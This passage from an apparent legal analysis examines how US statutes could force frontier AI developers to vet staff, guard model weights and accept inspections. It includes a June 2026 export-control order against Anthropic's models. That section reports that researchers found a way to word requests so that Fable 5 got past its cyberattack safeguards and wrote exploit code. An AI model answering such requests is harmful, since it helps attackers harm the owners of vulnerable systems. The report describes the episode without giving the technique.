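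Officials might instead try to impose the full package by ordering the developer to accept a classified contract, which would seem to bring the cleared-contractor duties with it. But Title I applies to companies that the President finds "capable" of performing the contract, and a company with no facility clearance is not allowed to see the material it would need. The government would argue that "capable" means technically capable and that it could grant the clearance afterwards. But a clearance also requires the company's signature. Title I does not mention clearances, so a court would need some other reason to think that Congress meant to let a government order substitute for that signature.

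### Chips in exchange for security

The President could use the Act's allocation authority to impose security duties on developers without contracting with them. Frontier developers depend on AI chips that they buy or rent from a few suppliers. The President could order those suppliers to provide large quantities only to developers that vet their staff and guard their model weights. A developer could refuse these conditions, but it could not train its next model without the chips.

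The argument for this plan relies on the words "upon such conditions". Congress did not list the conditions or require them to concern price, quantity or delivery. Chips are plainly materials. The government could also argue that the condition protects what the chips produce, since steering scarce chips to a developer makes little sense if a foreign intelligence service can copy the finished model.

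The Act separately requires the President to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and defence needs for it must be impossible to meet otherwise without disrupting the civilian market enough to cause "appreciable hardship". The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition of using Title I in general. A rule about who may buy AI chips would require them even if they apply only to controls on general distribution.

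The first finding might be easy to make, given the demand for chips. The second is harder to make because it concerns the military's need for chips, and an official who wants developers to lock their server rooms is not trying to fix a military chip shortage. The official could say that the armed forces need secure models, but the order would allocate chips, not models.

The company could also point out that Presidents hardly used the allocation power for decades, since the Supreme Court counted a similar lack of precedent against the tariffs. If the President could make the required findings, a condition closely tied to the chips, such as a ban on passing them to a foreign buyer, would probably survive, but a requirement to fingerprint the buyer's researchers probably would not. If H.R. 7688 became law, a President might also need to declare an emergency before imposing either condition.

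### Inspections under section 705

Section 705 covers inspection of the "premises or property" of any person, which is wide enough to include a developer's offices and data centres. But if the developer has no rated order or allocation, the government again has to rely on the sentence on industry studies added in 2003.

The government would say that a visit is one way to obtain information, and that nobody can assess an industry's security from questionnaires alone. The developer would answer that the first sentence of section 705 lists obtaining information and inspecting premises separately, while the 2003 sentence mentions only obtaining information. It could add that Congress had in mind studies of what American industry can make. The government would reply, fairly, that an industry is less able to support defence if a rival can steal its main product.

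The section also requires a competent authority to define an inspection's scope and purpose beforehand, and the government must be sure that no agency already has adequate data. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution generally requires workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant when a business refuses to let them in. The Court made an exception for a few closely regulated industries, but AI is not clearly one of them. Cleared contractors accept surprise searches of desk drawers, but the government would find it hard to justify such a search of a private AI developer.

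An inspection would be more useful to the government if it came after a valid rated order with security terms, because inspectors could then check whether the company was complying with those terms.

### The example developer under the Act

The Act could plausibly impose something close to two of the six cleared-contractor duties on the example developer, incident reporting and disclosure of foreign ownership, because both require giving the government information. As part of a defined study, Commerce could ask the company to list attempted thefts of its weights over the past year, name its foreign shareholders and state how many employees can copy the model. It could also require the company to keep records for later questions. A one-off questionnaire would be easier to defend legally than a permanent duty to report every incident within days, which would face the same objection as the 2024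 proposal.

If H.R. 7688 passed, it would make information about individual employees harder to get, because it would bar the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. Officials could probably still ask how many of the thousand non-citizens can open the weights, but might not be able to demand their background files. Present law allows officials to visit the offices, subject to the limits on inspections, though they may need a warrant.

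Vetted staff, controlled storage and an insider-threat programme would require the company to change how it works, so the government could not impose them under section 705 and would need Title I. If the developer already sells a separately hosted version of its model, a rated order could give the Pentagon priority for it and include the security terms that other buyers get. Most of the 3,000 employees would notice no difference. An allocation order could put pressure on the whole company by cutting off its chips, but the company would also have a better chance of defeating that order in court than any other.

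Refusing to answer a section 705 demand is punishable by up to a $10,000 fine, a year in prison, or both. H.R. 7688 would raise the fine to $100,000. Neither fine would do much to deter a frontier developer, though the prison term might deter its executives. A court order is more useful to the government, and the Act lets the President seek one as soon as he believes a company is about to break the law. The company could use the same hearing to argue that the government's demand exceeds what the Act authorizes.

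## The June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign engineers, from accessing two of the company's models. It withdrew the order eighteen days later, after Anthropic made promises about security. Export controls let officials stop a company from supplying others, whereas the Defense Production Act lets them require a company to supply the government.

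### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. The company released Fable 5 to the general public with safeguards that block help with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small group of partners for defending computer systems. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

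Amazon researchers then found a way to word requests so that Fable 5 would look for software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the technique made a cyber weapon workable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the model or withdraw it. Anthropic said the technique had turned up only minor flaws, and that every model it tested, including some of its own older and weaker ones, could write the same exploit code. Nobody outside the dispute has published a test that settles how much the technique mattered.

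At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located" (NewsTimes, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, 2026). He threatened criminal and civil penalties for disobedience. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Spencer Fane. It could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

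Two weeks of almost daily talks followed. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again that Anthropic could supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations listed in an annex, to their foreign employees and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 American institutions. The letter did not release Fable 5, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports.

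On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Lutnick's third letter lists three commitments by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for model releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity. He reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

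### Is-informed letters and deemed exports

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls through the Export Administration Regulations, which list controlled items and the destinations to which exporting them requires a licence. A company can normally check whether its product is listed.

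In an is-informed letter, the Bureau of Industry and Security privately tells one company that it now needs a licence, without public notice or a chance to comment first. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American suppliers of chips and chipmaking equipment about particular Chinese customers, and has often followed them with a public rule. Anthropic received the same kind of letter, but it covered every foreign national worldwide instead of a few named buyers.

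Under the deemed-export rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country. For example, an Ohio laboratory that makes a controlled coating may need a licence before a Brazilian chemist it employs on a work visa can read the formula, even though the document never leaves the building.

Lawful permanent residents cannot get an ordinary clearance, but they are not foreign persons under this rule. A deemed-export control on OpenAI's weights would therefore not have kept them from the engineer accused of hiding a recorder.

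Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, section 744.22 of the regulations, restricts exports that could help the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Paragraph (b), as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, lets officials tell a company that "specific exports" need a licence because of an unacceptable risk of diversion to such services.

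The second is 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), part of the 2018 Act. It directs the Commerce Secretary to control emerging technologies essential to national security and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used this power before.

### How the order resembled a clearance rule

Cleared contractors must keep secret material from anyone the government has not approved. For two weeks, Anthropic had to restrict access to its own product in much the same way. A Canadian researcher on a work visa could not lawfully use the company's newest model without a licence, even if she had helped build it.

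The order was harsher than the clearance rules in one respect. A defence manufacturer can move an uncleared engineer to its commercial division, but Anthropic had less room to do this because Fable 5 was its main new commercial product. The order was much looser in other respects. Anthropic's American employees needed no vetting, and the order did not specify how the company should store the weights or whom it should put in charge of insider threats.

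The terms of the withdrawal look like two more cleared-contractor duties. Telling the government about malicious activity is a form of incident reporting. Anthropic also offered officials early access to its most capable models, with company engineers to help them test, which somewhat resembles inspection. But these promises mostly concern customers who misuse a model, so a company could keep them all and still guard its weights poorly.

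Anthropic's promises also differ from a contractor's duties, which are set out in published rules and a signed agreement. The law firm Spencer Fane points out that nobody has disclosed the exact terms of the promises, that Lutnick set no criteria for reimposing the controls, and that the company has no right to a hearing or an appeal before they are reimposed. The firm is not neutral, because it represented a customer that sued over the order, but the quoted text of the letter supports its account.

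### Whether using a model releases it

The deemed-export rule applies only to a "release" of technology or source code. A customer who asks Fable 5 to fix a program sends text to Anthropic's servers and gets text back, without seeing the model's weights, architecture or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. If that reasoning applies to a chatbot, Commerce had no power over foreign customers inside the United States.

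Customers abroad raise a slightly different question. Sending an item out of the country is an ordinary export, but Commerce has to contend with the fact that nothing clearly leaves when a customer uses a model remotely. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that using software remotely on a cloud server is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies have relied on the opinions for years, and the bureau still has them on its website.

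The House seems to have shared that view. In January it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use, and critics of the order ask why it would have done so if Commerce already had the power. The bill is useful but not strong evidence, because it reflects what one chamber thought in 2026, while a court would be interpreting a statute from 2018.

Commerce could reply that use can amount to a transfer, because a rival can send a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has itself accused foreign laboratories, including DeepSeek, of doing this. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Skilled engineers can sometimes recover source code from object code, yet the regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export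 rule.

The comparison works well for foreigners inside the United States but less well for customers abroad, because the regulations do control software exports. Even for customers abroad, Commerce would have to explain why asking the model about a spreadsheet counts as a step in copying it, since distillation takes enormous numbers of queries and the order covered even someone who sent only one.

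The weights are an easier case for the government because an engineer who can open the files has the weights themselves. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026) calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and Harvard Law Review agrees that access to them is probably a release. One remaining doubt is that the regulations define technology as information "required" to develop, produce or use some item, and Lutnick's letter did not name the item. A court would probably still treat the weights as technology, since they are plainly necessary for running the model.

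A control on weights would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive them. It would apply to the company's own foreign staff, and Rozenshtein warns that it could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worries officials. But staff with access to the weights matter most for preventing theft, so the part of the June order with the firmest legal basis is also the part closest to a security rule.

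### A worldwide ban on narrow authority

Both provisions that Lutnick cited are narrower than his order. Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence services in a defined group of countries, but he applied it to ordinary users elsewhere, such as a nurse in Norway. Officials might argue that every foreign user poses a diversion risk because anyone abroad could pass an account to Chinese intelligence. The regulation does cover diversion, which lets the bureau control sales to middlemen. But it also refers to "specific exports", and the diversion argument has no clear limit, since an American could hand over a password just as easily.

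Mayer Brown doubts much of the order but accepts that there was a factual basis for fearing that foreign military intelligence would want these models, given their reported hacking ability. That basis would support a narrower letter requiring a licence for customers in China and Russia, or for intermediaries with links to them. It is a much weaker justification for covering Anthropic's own employees in San Francisco.

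The interim controls in section 4817(b)(1) apply to "technology identified pursuant to subsection (a)". Subsection (a) of the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* sets up an identification process that involves the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and must include a public comment period. If frontier models had not been identified through that process, the interim controls could not apply to them.

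Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House committee in July that no interagency review took place and that none was necessary, because is-informed letters do not follow the procedure for licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). His explanation holds for section 744.22, which lets the bureau write to a company directly, but it does not address section 4817, which requires the technology to be identified first. Commerce could argue from the word "interim", since an interim measure usually fills the gap before a final one, but on a plain reading that gap comes after identification.

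### Outputs, published software and emergency powers

Rozenshtein suggests a way around the release problem. If a customer asks for working attack code, the answer may be information needed to use a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. The answer would then be "technology" that the customer clearly received, and sending it abroad would be an export.

The theory suits a narrow order about attack code better than the one Lutnick issued. His letter named the two models and did not mention outputs. Most outputs, such as a translated email, are not technology under any definition, so the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous ones. The two sides disputed that point. Harvard Law Review adds that outputs the model has not yet written are at most potential access, and the bureau has said that potential access does not count.

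Anthropic had a possible defence, because the regulations do not cover software that its maker has published or widely disseminated, and hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5. Letting people use a program on one's own servers may not amount to publishing it, but Commerce would have trouble denying that this is publication while also claiming that use is a release. If using Fable 5 gives people the technology, Anthropic had already given it to the public, and if it doesn't, foreign customers had received nothing that needed a licence. Mythos 5 went to only a few partners, so the company could not have made the same argument about that model.

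IEEPA, the emergency statute from the tariff case, would be no easier to use. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia, which rest on it, already forbid some cloud services. But the statute's Berman Amendment stops the President from using it to restrict "informational materials". That phrase arguably covers a model's answers, and perhaps the model itself.

The existing emergency over foreign threats to information technology, declared in Executive Order 13873, is also a poor fit because it was aimed at imports and requires officials to identify particular foreign adversaries. A President could fix this by declaring a new emergency, but could not waive the Berman Amendment by declaration. Commerce would also struggle to cite the Treasury's cloud sanctions as a precedent for its own order because the two departments act under different statutes.

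### The lawsuit and the questions from Congress

Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. On June 23 it sued in the federal court in Washington, DC, asking a judge to cancel the order and block its enforcement. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) summarises Legion's claim that the government had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act and IEEPA. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials.

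Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, and Legion then dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). No judge ruled on any of the arguments. This timing favours the government in practice, because Commerce can impose such an order in an evening and lift it before a court can hear the case. A company that depends on officials' goodwill for its next release also has reason to negotiate instead of suing.

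Four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions on June 18 (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether Commerce had followed the process in section 4817, what evidence it had of a military-intelligence risk, whether other companies' models had the same abilities, and whether it planned to send similar letters to other developers. They wanted answers by June 26.

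Ten days before the June 12 letter, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary review of new models and disclaimed any mandatory licence. When Kessler testified in July, a congressman asked him what would happen if a developer declined to take part. Kessler replied that companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". His answer suggests that the order against Anthropic is useful to officials as a warning, even if a court would have struck most of it down.

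### The AI Diffusion Rule

Commerce had tried a more orthodox approach to weights in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The AI Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the control list to cover the weights of the most capable closed models. It also capped exports of AI chips to many countries. To receive some of the largest shipments, companies would have had to meet US government standards for the security of their data centres' buildings, networks and staff.

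The rule dealt with two of the weaknesses in the June order. It was public and applied to every developer in the same position, and it named the weights as the controlled item, which avoided the question of whether a chat was an export. But its security standards were only a condition of exporting, so a developer that kept its weights and chips in the country did not have to meet them.

In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule, saying it "would have stifled American innovation". Harvard Law Review treats the entry for weights as gone, but Mayer Brown describes a policy of not enforcing the rule. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) also describes the entry as unenforced.

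If the entry still formally exists, Commerce could begin to enforce it again fairly quickly. If not, officials would have to write a new one, and Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a temporary category for items the bureau has not yet classified. Either course would give a control on weights a sounder basis than the letter to Anthropic had.

### The example developer under a licence

If Commerce put the example developer's weights on the control list for all destinations, perhaps 400 of its thousand non-citizens would need no licence because they are permanent residents. The other 600 would need one, and the company would find it hard to keep a fifth of its staff away from its only model. It could not simply stop hiring foreigners, because discrimination law limits hiring by nationality.

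The company would therefore apply for a licence, and Commerce could attach conditions. Commerce might require the company to name each foreign employee who may open the weights, keep the files on isolated machines, log every copy, report attempted thefts and let the bureau's agents check the logs. Those conditions come close to controlled access, incident reporting and inspection, with vetting of the foreign staff. Commerce could also use the application to ask about foreign shareholders.

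Export-licence conditions are harder to justify for American employees. Commerce could easily defend requiring everyone to use the same locked system, since a foreign engineer could otherwise get the files from an American colleague. But having the government fingerprint 2,000 citizens has little to do with releasing technology to foreigners, and the company could fairly object that Commerce was using an export licence to regulate people who receive no export.

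The licence requirement would apply to foreign customers only if Commerce won the argument about remote use. The developer might then have to check the nationality of everyone who opened an account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* already advises companies to consider that burden. If Commerce lost, the company could keep selling access abroad without a licence while its staff worked under one.

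A company that sells only to Americans and employs only citizens and permanent residents makes no exports or deemed exports. It needs no licence, so Commerce has nothing to attach conditions to. In the regulations, Lutnick's phrase "transfer (in-country)" means a transfer within a foreign country, so it does not cover dealings inside the United States.

The 2018 Act contains one power that does not depend on an export. It requires the President to control what Americans do in connection with foreign military intelligence services, weapons of mass destruction and a few similar matters, as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021) sets out. Officials could use that power against an employee who knowingly helped a foreign spy, but not to make his employer secure its server room.

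## Secrecy orders under the Invention Secrecy Act

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets defence agencies bar an American inventor from disclosing an invention she developed privately with her own money. Export controls, by contrast, apply only when technology is exported or a foreigner receives it, and classification by executive order requires some government claim to the information. But a secrecy order under the Act applies only to inventions described in patent applications, and developers don't need a patent to train or sell a model.

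### From application to order

An inventor who wants a US patent must send the Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) a description that would let other specialists reproduce the invention. The office normally publishes the description after 18 months. It first screens every application for national security risks, whoever filed it (Locke, *The Invention Secrecy Act*, 2019).

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent* sets two standards for secrecy orders. If the government has a property interest in the invention, as it might in a Navy laboratory's sonar device, the agency's head need only think that disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security. If it has no such interest, the Commissioner for Patents first decides whether disclosure might be detrimental and, if so, opens the application to the Defense Department and other defence agencies. An agency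 can then obtain an order only if it concludes that disclosure "would be" detrimental. In both cases the Commissioner must issue the order once the agency asks for it.

The difference matters most when officials are unsure. If an official thinks there is a one in ten chance that publishing a new radar coating would help an enemy, that could justify silencing the Navy's own engineer, but it should not be enough to silence a private company. The Federation of American Scientists, a non-profit group that tracks government secrecy, cites a 2010 Pentagon directive that draws the same distinction. The group adds that the directive does not define "detrimental", and that the word sets a lower bar than the "damage" required for classification. Around 1970, government agencies told reviewers to consider restricting solar cells that were more than 20% efficient. Under a standard that broad, officials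 could easily find a risk in a method for training models that break into computer networks.

An order lasts for up to a year, and the Commissioner must renew it each time the agency finds that the national interest still requires secrecy. An order in force during a declared national emergency lasts until six months after the emergency ends. President Truman's 1950 emergency kept orders in force until the late 1970s. Presidents still declare emergencies often, but the USPTO's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2025) describes renewal as yearly.

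### Appeals, compensation and penalties

An inventor can petition the USPTO to cancel an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency for a decision. She can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The USPTO expects about five petitions a year, although more than 6,000 orders are in force. Many applicants work for the government or its contractors and may not mind the secrecy, so the low number does not show that inventors have given up on appeals.

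She can also claim compensation for harm the order causes and for any use the government makes of her invention. She can do so only after the USPTO tells her that it would have allowed the patent if not for the order. If she and the agency cannot agree on a full settlement, the agency may pay up to 75% of what it considers fair, and Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951* notes that she may sue for the rest.

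A suit for compensation over a secrecy order is hard to win because the order prevents the inventor from finding the customers who would show what the invention is worth. In *Constant v. United States*, a court let an inventor sue over lost financing and licensing deals, but he recovered nothing after a trial because his evidence was speculative. An appeals court later held in *Hornback v. United States* that the Act's compensation scheme is the only remedy, so an inventor cannot claim a taking under the Fifth Amendment instead.

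Anyone who knows of an order and wilfully discloses the invention without permission faces a fine of up to $10,000, two years in prison, or both. The inventor may also lose the application and any claim to compensation. Inventors cannot avoid the screening by filing abroad first, because an invention made in the United States needs a licence for foreign filing unless six months have passed since the inventor filed in the United States. Locke notes that this rule applies regardless of the inventor's citizenship.

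### Three types of order

The USPTO issues three types of order. The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* describes a range from simple export limits to full classification with secure storage.

- Type 1 restricts exports. The company may still share the invention at home for legitimate business purposes, and may apply for patents in certain approved countries.
- Type 2 covers applications that contain classified technical data. The company must treat the data like any other classified material, which means approved storage and access only for cleared people.
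- Type 3, the general order, covers everything else, including orders requested by agencies outside the Defense Department. It typically forbids disclosure to anyone who did not already know of the invention, including the company's own employees, unless the USPTO grants a permit.

A Type 2 secrecy order imposes the duties closest to those of a cleared contractor, but the USPTO generally uses it for companies that already have a security agreement with the Defense Department, so it adds little to their existing duties. A company with no clearance is more likely to receive a Type 1 or Type 3 order.

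A Type 3 order limits who may learn about the invention, which resembles a cleared contractor's duty to control access. But the government does not vet the people who already know about the invention, and the order does not require the company to run an insider-threat programme, report suspicious incidents, allow government inspections or disclose its foreign owners.

### How often orders fall on private inventors

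Most secrecy orders cover work that the government paid for. In those cases, as the Federation of American Scientists puts it, the government is silencing itself. Orders on inventions developed without government support are called "John Doe" orders. The figures below come from the USPTO, and the Federation's *Invention Secrecy Activity* publishes those from 2020 onwards.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | All orders in force at year end |
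|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 121 | 49 | 5,680 |
| 2017 | 132 | 39 | 5,784 |
| 2018 | 85 | 43 | 5,792 |
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 6,471 |

Private inventors received about half of the new secrecy orders in 2018, 2020 and 2021, but none in 2024, when the number of new orders nearly tripled to 356. The Navy and the Air Force requested 281 of them. *Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026), a video by a patent attorney, gives a later total of 6,543 orders in force and 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025.

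The public record does not show whether any of the orders concern AI. The figures do not show what the inventions were, and the government has not released the criteria it currently uses. The number of private orders is tiny beside the hundreds of thousands of applications that the USPTO screens each year, so a developer that files a patent application runs a small risk of receiving a secrecy order unless officials single out AI.

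### The 1978 cryptography order and the 1980 hearings

In 1978 the National Security Agency obtained a secrecy order on the Phasorphone, a privately developed device that scrambled a caller's voice so that eavesdroppers could not understand it. The inventors complained to the press, and the agency withdrew the order a few months later. Publicity is the most likely reason, since no court had ruled against the agency. The government may also have had little to gain from a court fight over whether it could stop people from selling private telephones.

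A House subcommittee held hearings in February, March and August 1980 on the secrecy of private inventions and other research, including the constitutional objections. The House Committee on Government Operations published them in 1981 as *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. Its December 1980 report of the same title observed that invention secrecy was "founded and shaped in times of war". This mattered because Congress had never clearly explained why private inventions should be kept secret in peacetime. When Congress passed the Act, the national emergency Truman had declared was already in force.

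Congress did not change the Act's basic test afterwards. The main later amendment to section 181, in 1999, extended the section to cover the publication of applications, because the USPTO was about to start publishing them before granting patents.

Courts have not settled the constitutional question either. Budimir and Desanka Damnjanovic, who had invented a defence against heat-seeking missiles, sued the Air Force in 2014 over its secrecy orders on their work. They argued that a ban on describing the invention to customers violated the First Amendment. The judge dismissed that claim in 2015 because the government had already lifted the orders and the couple faced no continuing restriction. The government then paid them $63,000 to settle their claim for compensation. Officials could avoid a ruling by withdrawing the restriction, as with the June 2026 order against Anthropic.

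The Federation of American Scientists calls John Doe orders "constitutionally suspect" because they are a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens. This objection would be strongest for a researcher who wanted to publish a training method, while a company that wanted to keep the method secret would have less reason to raise it.

### Why model weights fall outside the Act

The government can't issue a secrecy order until someone files a patent application, and the Act does not let officials demand one. Locke points out that only inventors who seek US patent protection have to disclose their inventions to the USPTO. The example developer can train its model, sell access to it and keep the weights on its own servers without ever filing an application.

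The developer also has good commercial reasons not to file a patent application. Patents protect inventions such as machines and processes, and model weights are a long list of numbers, which is neither. The company could apply for a patent on its architecture and training recipe instead, but rivals could read the description once the USPTO published it. Trade secrecy suits a developer better because it protects valuable information for as long as the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Cohen IP Law Group's *Navigating The 2026 IP Minefield* (2026) lists algorithms, source code and unique architectures as examples of what trade secrecy can protect, and weights would qualify on the same reasoning.

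The Act was also designed to keep the government's own patent system from publishing dangerous information, not to prevent theft. A secrecy order does not address poorly secured servers.

If a developer applied to patent a training method, officials might put the method under a secrecy order and argue that the order also covers the finished weights, as material information about the method. This argument would be weak, because the weights usually reveal little about how the developer trained the model. It would be stronger if the application covered an unusual architecture, since nobody can run the weights without it. Even then, the order would restrict what the developer could disclose but wouldn't set rules for storing the files.

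### AI inventions the Act could reach

Chips are the easiest case for a secrecy order because their designers have reason to seek patents. A competitor can buy a chip and take it apart, so trade secrecy protects the design poorly after the first sale. If the design would help a foreign military build better computers, the Defense Department could seek an order before the USPTO published the patent application. An export-control order would let the designer keep working with American customers, but a general order could make the chip impossible to sell.

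A company can use a training method for years without disclosing it, so it has less reason to patent it. Some of these patents are also hard to get. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), the appeals court for patent cases held that applying generic machine learning to new data isn't patentable without a specific technical improvement. The USPTO has encouraged its examiners to be more open to practical applications, according to Cohen IP Law Group.

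The government can impose a secrecy order on a pending patent application, so it could bar an inventor from disclosing a method that would never have earned a patent. The inventor might then get no compensation, because the right to claim it begins only when the USPTO finds that the application would be ready to approve without the order.

Suppose the example developer finds a way to train its model with a tenth of the usual computing power and applies for a patent. The Defense Department concludes that publication would help foreign militaries, and the USPTO issues a general order. The forty researchers who already know the method, including those who are not US citizens, could keep using it. The company would need a permit to teach it to a new employee, even an American one, and could not describe it at a conference. It could keep selling the model, since the model's answers do not reveal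 how it was trained.

The order would not affect the other 2,960 employees unless they needed to learn the method, and those who could already open the weights would still be able to. The company's lawyers would probably advise it to keep its next training method a trade secret, in which case the USPTO would have no patent application to screen.

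## United States v. Progressive and the constitutional limits on making private information secret

Officials can classify information only if the government has some claim to it, and they can issue a secrecy order only after someone applies for a patent. The Atomic Energy Act has neither limit. It makes most information about nuclear weapons secret by statute, including information that private citizens work out themselves, so it is the closest American model for a law that would make frontier model weights secret. A court has directly weighed that kind of secrecy against freedom of speech only once, in United States v. Progressive (1979), and the case ended before an appeals court ruled.

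Such a law could require a developer to secure its model weights, bar the company from releasing the weights or its researchers from describing how they trained the model, or bar it from selling access. A duty to secure the weights is the easiest of these to defend under the Constitution, and a ban on publishing research is the hardest. A ban on selling access raises separate questions about property and customers' speech.

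### Restricted Data

The Energy Department's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2018) define Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. The only exception is data that the government has declassified or moved to another category.

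The definition of Restricted Data covers information regardless of who owns or discovered it. Lawyers call this information "born secret" because, unlike other information, it is secret without an official having to classify it. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who thinks up a bomb design and sketches it on a napkin, which the government could in theory claim the right to seize. Under the U.S. Code's *Classification and declassification of Restricted Data*, such data stays secret until the government finds that publishing it would pose no undue risk.

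Nuclear secrecy began with scientists. Mark and Scher recount how physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, withheld their results from journals before and during the Second World War. One unpublished measurement showed that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and turned to heavy water, but could never get enough of it. Congress made secrecy compulsory in 1946 and loosened it in 1954 so that private industry could develop nuclear power.

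The U.S. Congress made it a crime for anyone who holds Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", to disclose it in order to injure the United States or help a foreign nation. The maximum penalty is life imprisonment, or ten years if the person only has reason to believe that the data will be used in that way. A separate offence requires no such intent or belief, but it covers only soldiers, officials, contractors, licence holders and their employees.

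These crimes concern disclosure. They don't require a private person who holds nuclear data to buy a safe, vet an assistant or let inspectors in. If Congress copied them for AI, it would therefore ban publishing but would still have to add the cleared-contractor duties separately.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer on energy and nuclear weapons, finished an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He wrote it for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, using public sources and interviews with scientists and Energy Department employees. He and the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy did not protect the country and kept citizens out of the debate about weapons.

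Judge Robert Warren's March 1979 opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, for the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, gives the sequence of events. On February 27 the magazine sent the article to the Energy Department and asked it to check the technical details. Officials decided that a significant portion was Restricted Data, asked the magazine not to publish it, and offered to help rewrite the secret parts. On March 7 the magazine's lawyer replied that it would publish unless the government promptly got a court order. The government sued on March 8, and Warren temporarily blocked publication on March 9.

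Both sides filed sworn statements from experts. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had helped build the first atomic bombs, said the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described. The magazine said a diligent reader could find everything in the article in public sources. Warren concluded that parts of the article were public but that it also contained concepts vital to the bomb that were not. He doubted it was a do-it-yourself guide, since building a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many skilled scientists, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. Only five countries then had the weapon.

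Warren based his decision on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly silenced the magazine, he would damage a cherished right, but the mistake could be corrected later. If he wrongly let it publish, the result could be nuclear war. He proposed a panel of five mediators, made up of weapons scientists, journalists and a lawyer, but the two sides did not agree to it. On March 26 he issued a preliminary injunction, an order that holds until trial. He believed no American court had restrained a publication this way before.

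### Why the Pentagon Papers case did not save the magazine

American courts presume that a prior restraint is unconstitutional. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931) the Supreme Court allowed a few exceptions, such as stopping publication of the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In *New York Times v. United States* (1971) it refused to stop two newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart, joined by Justice Byron White, wrote that the government had to show that disclosure would "surely" cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage".

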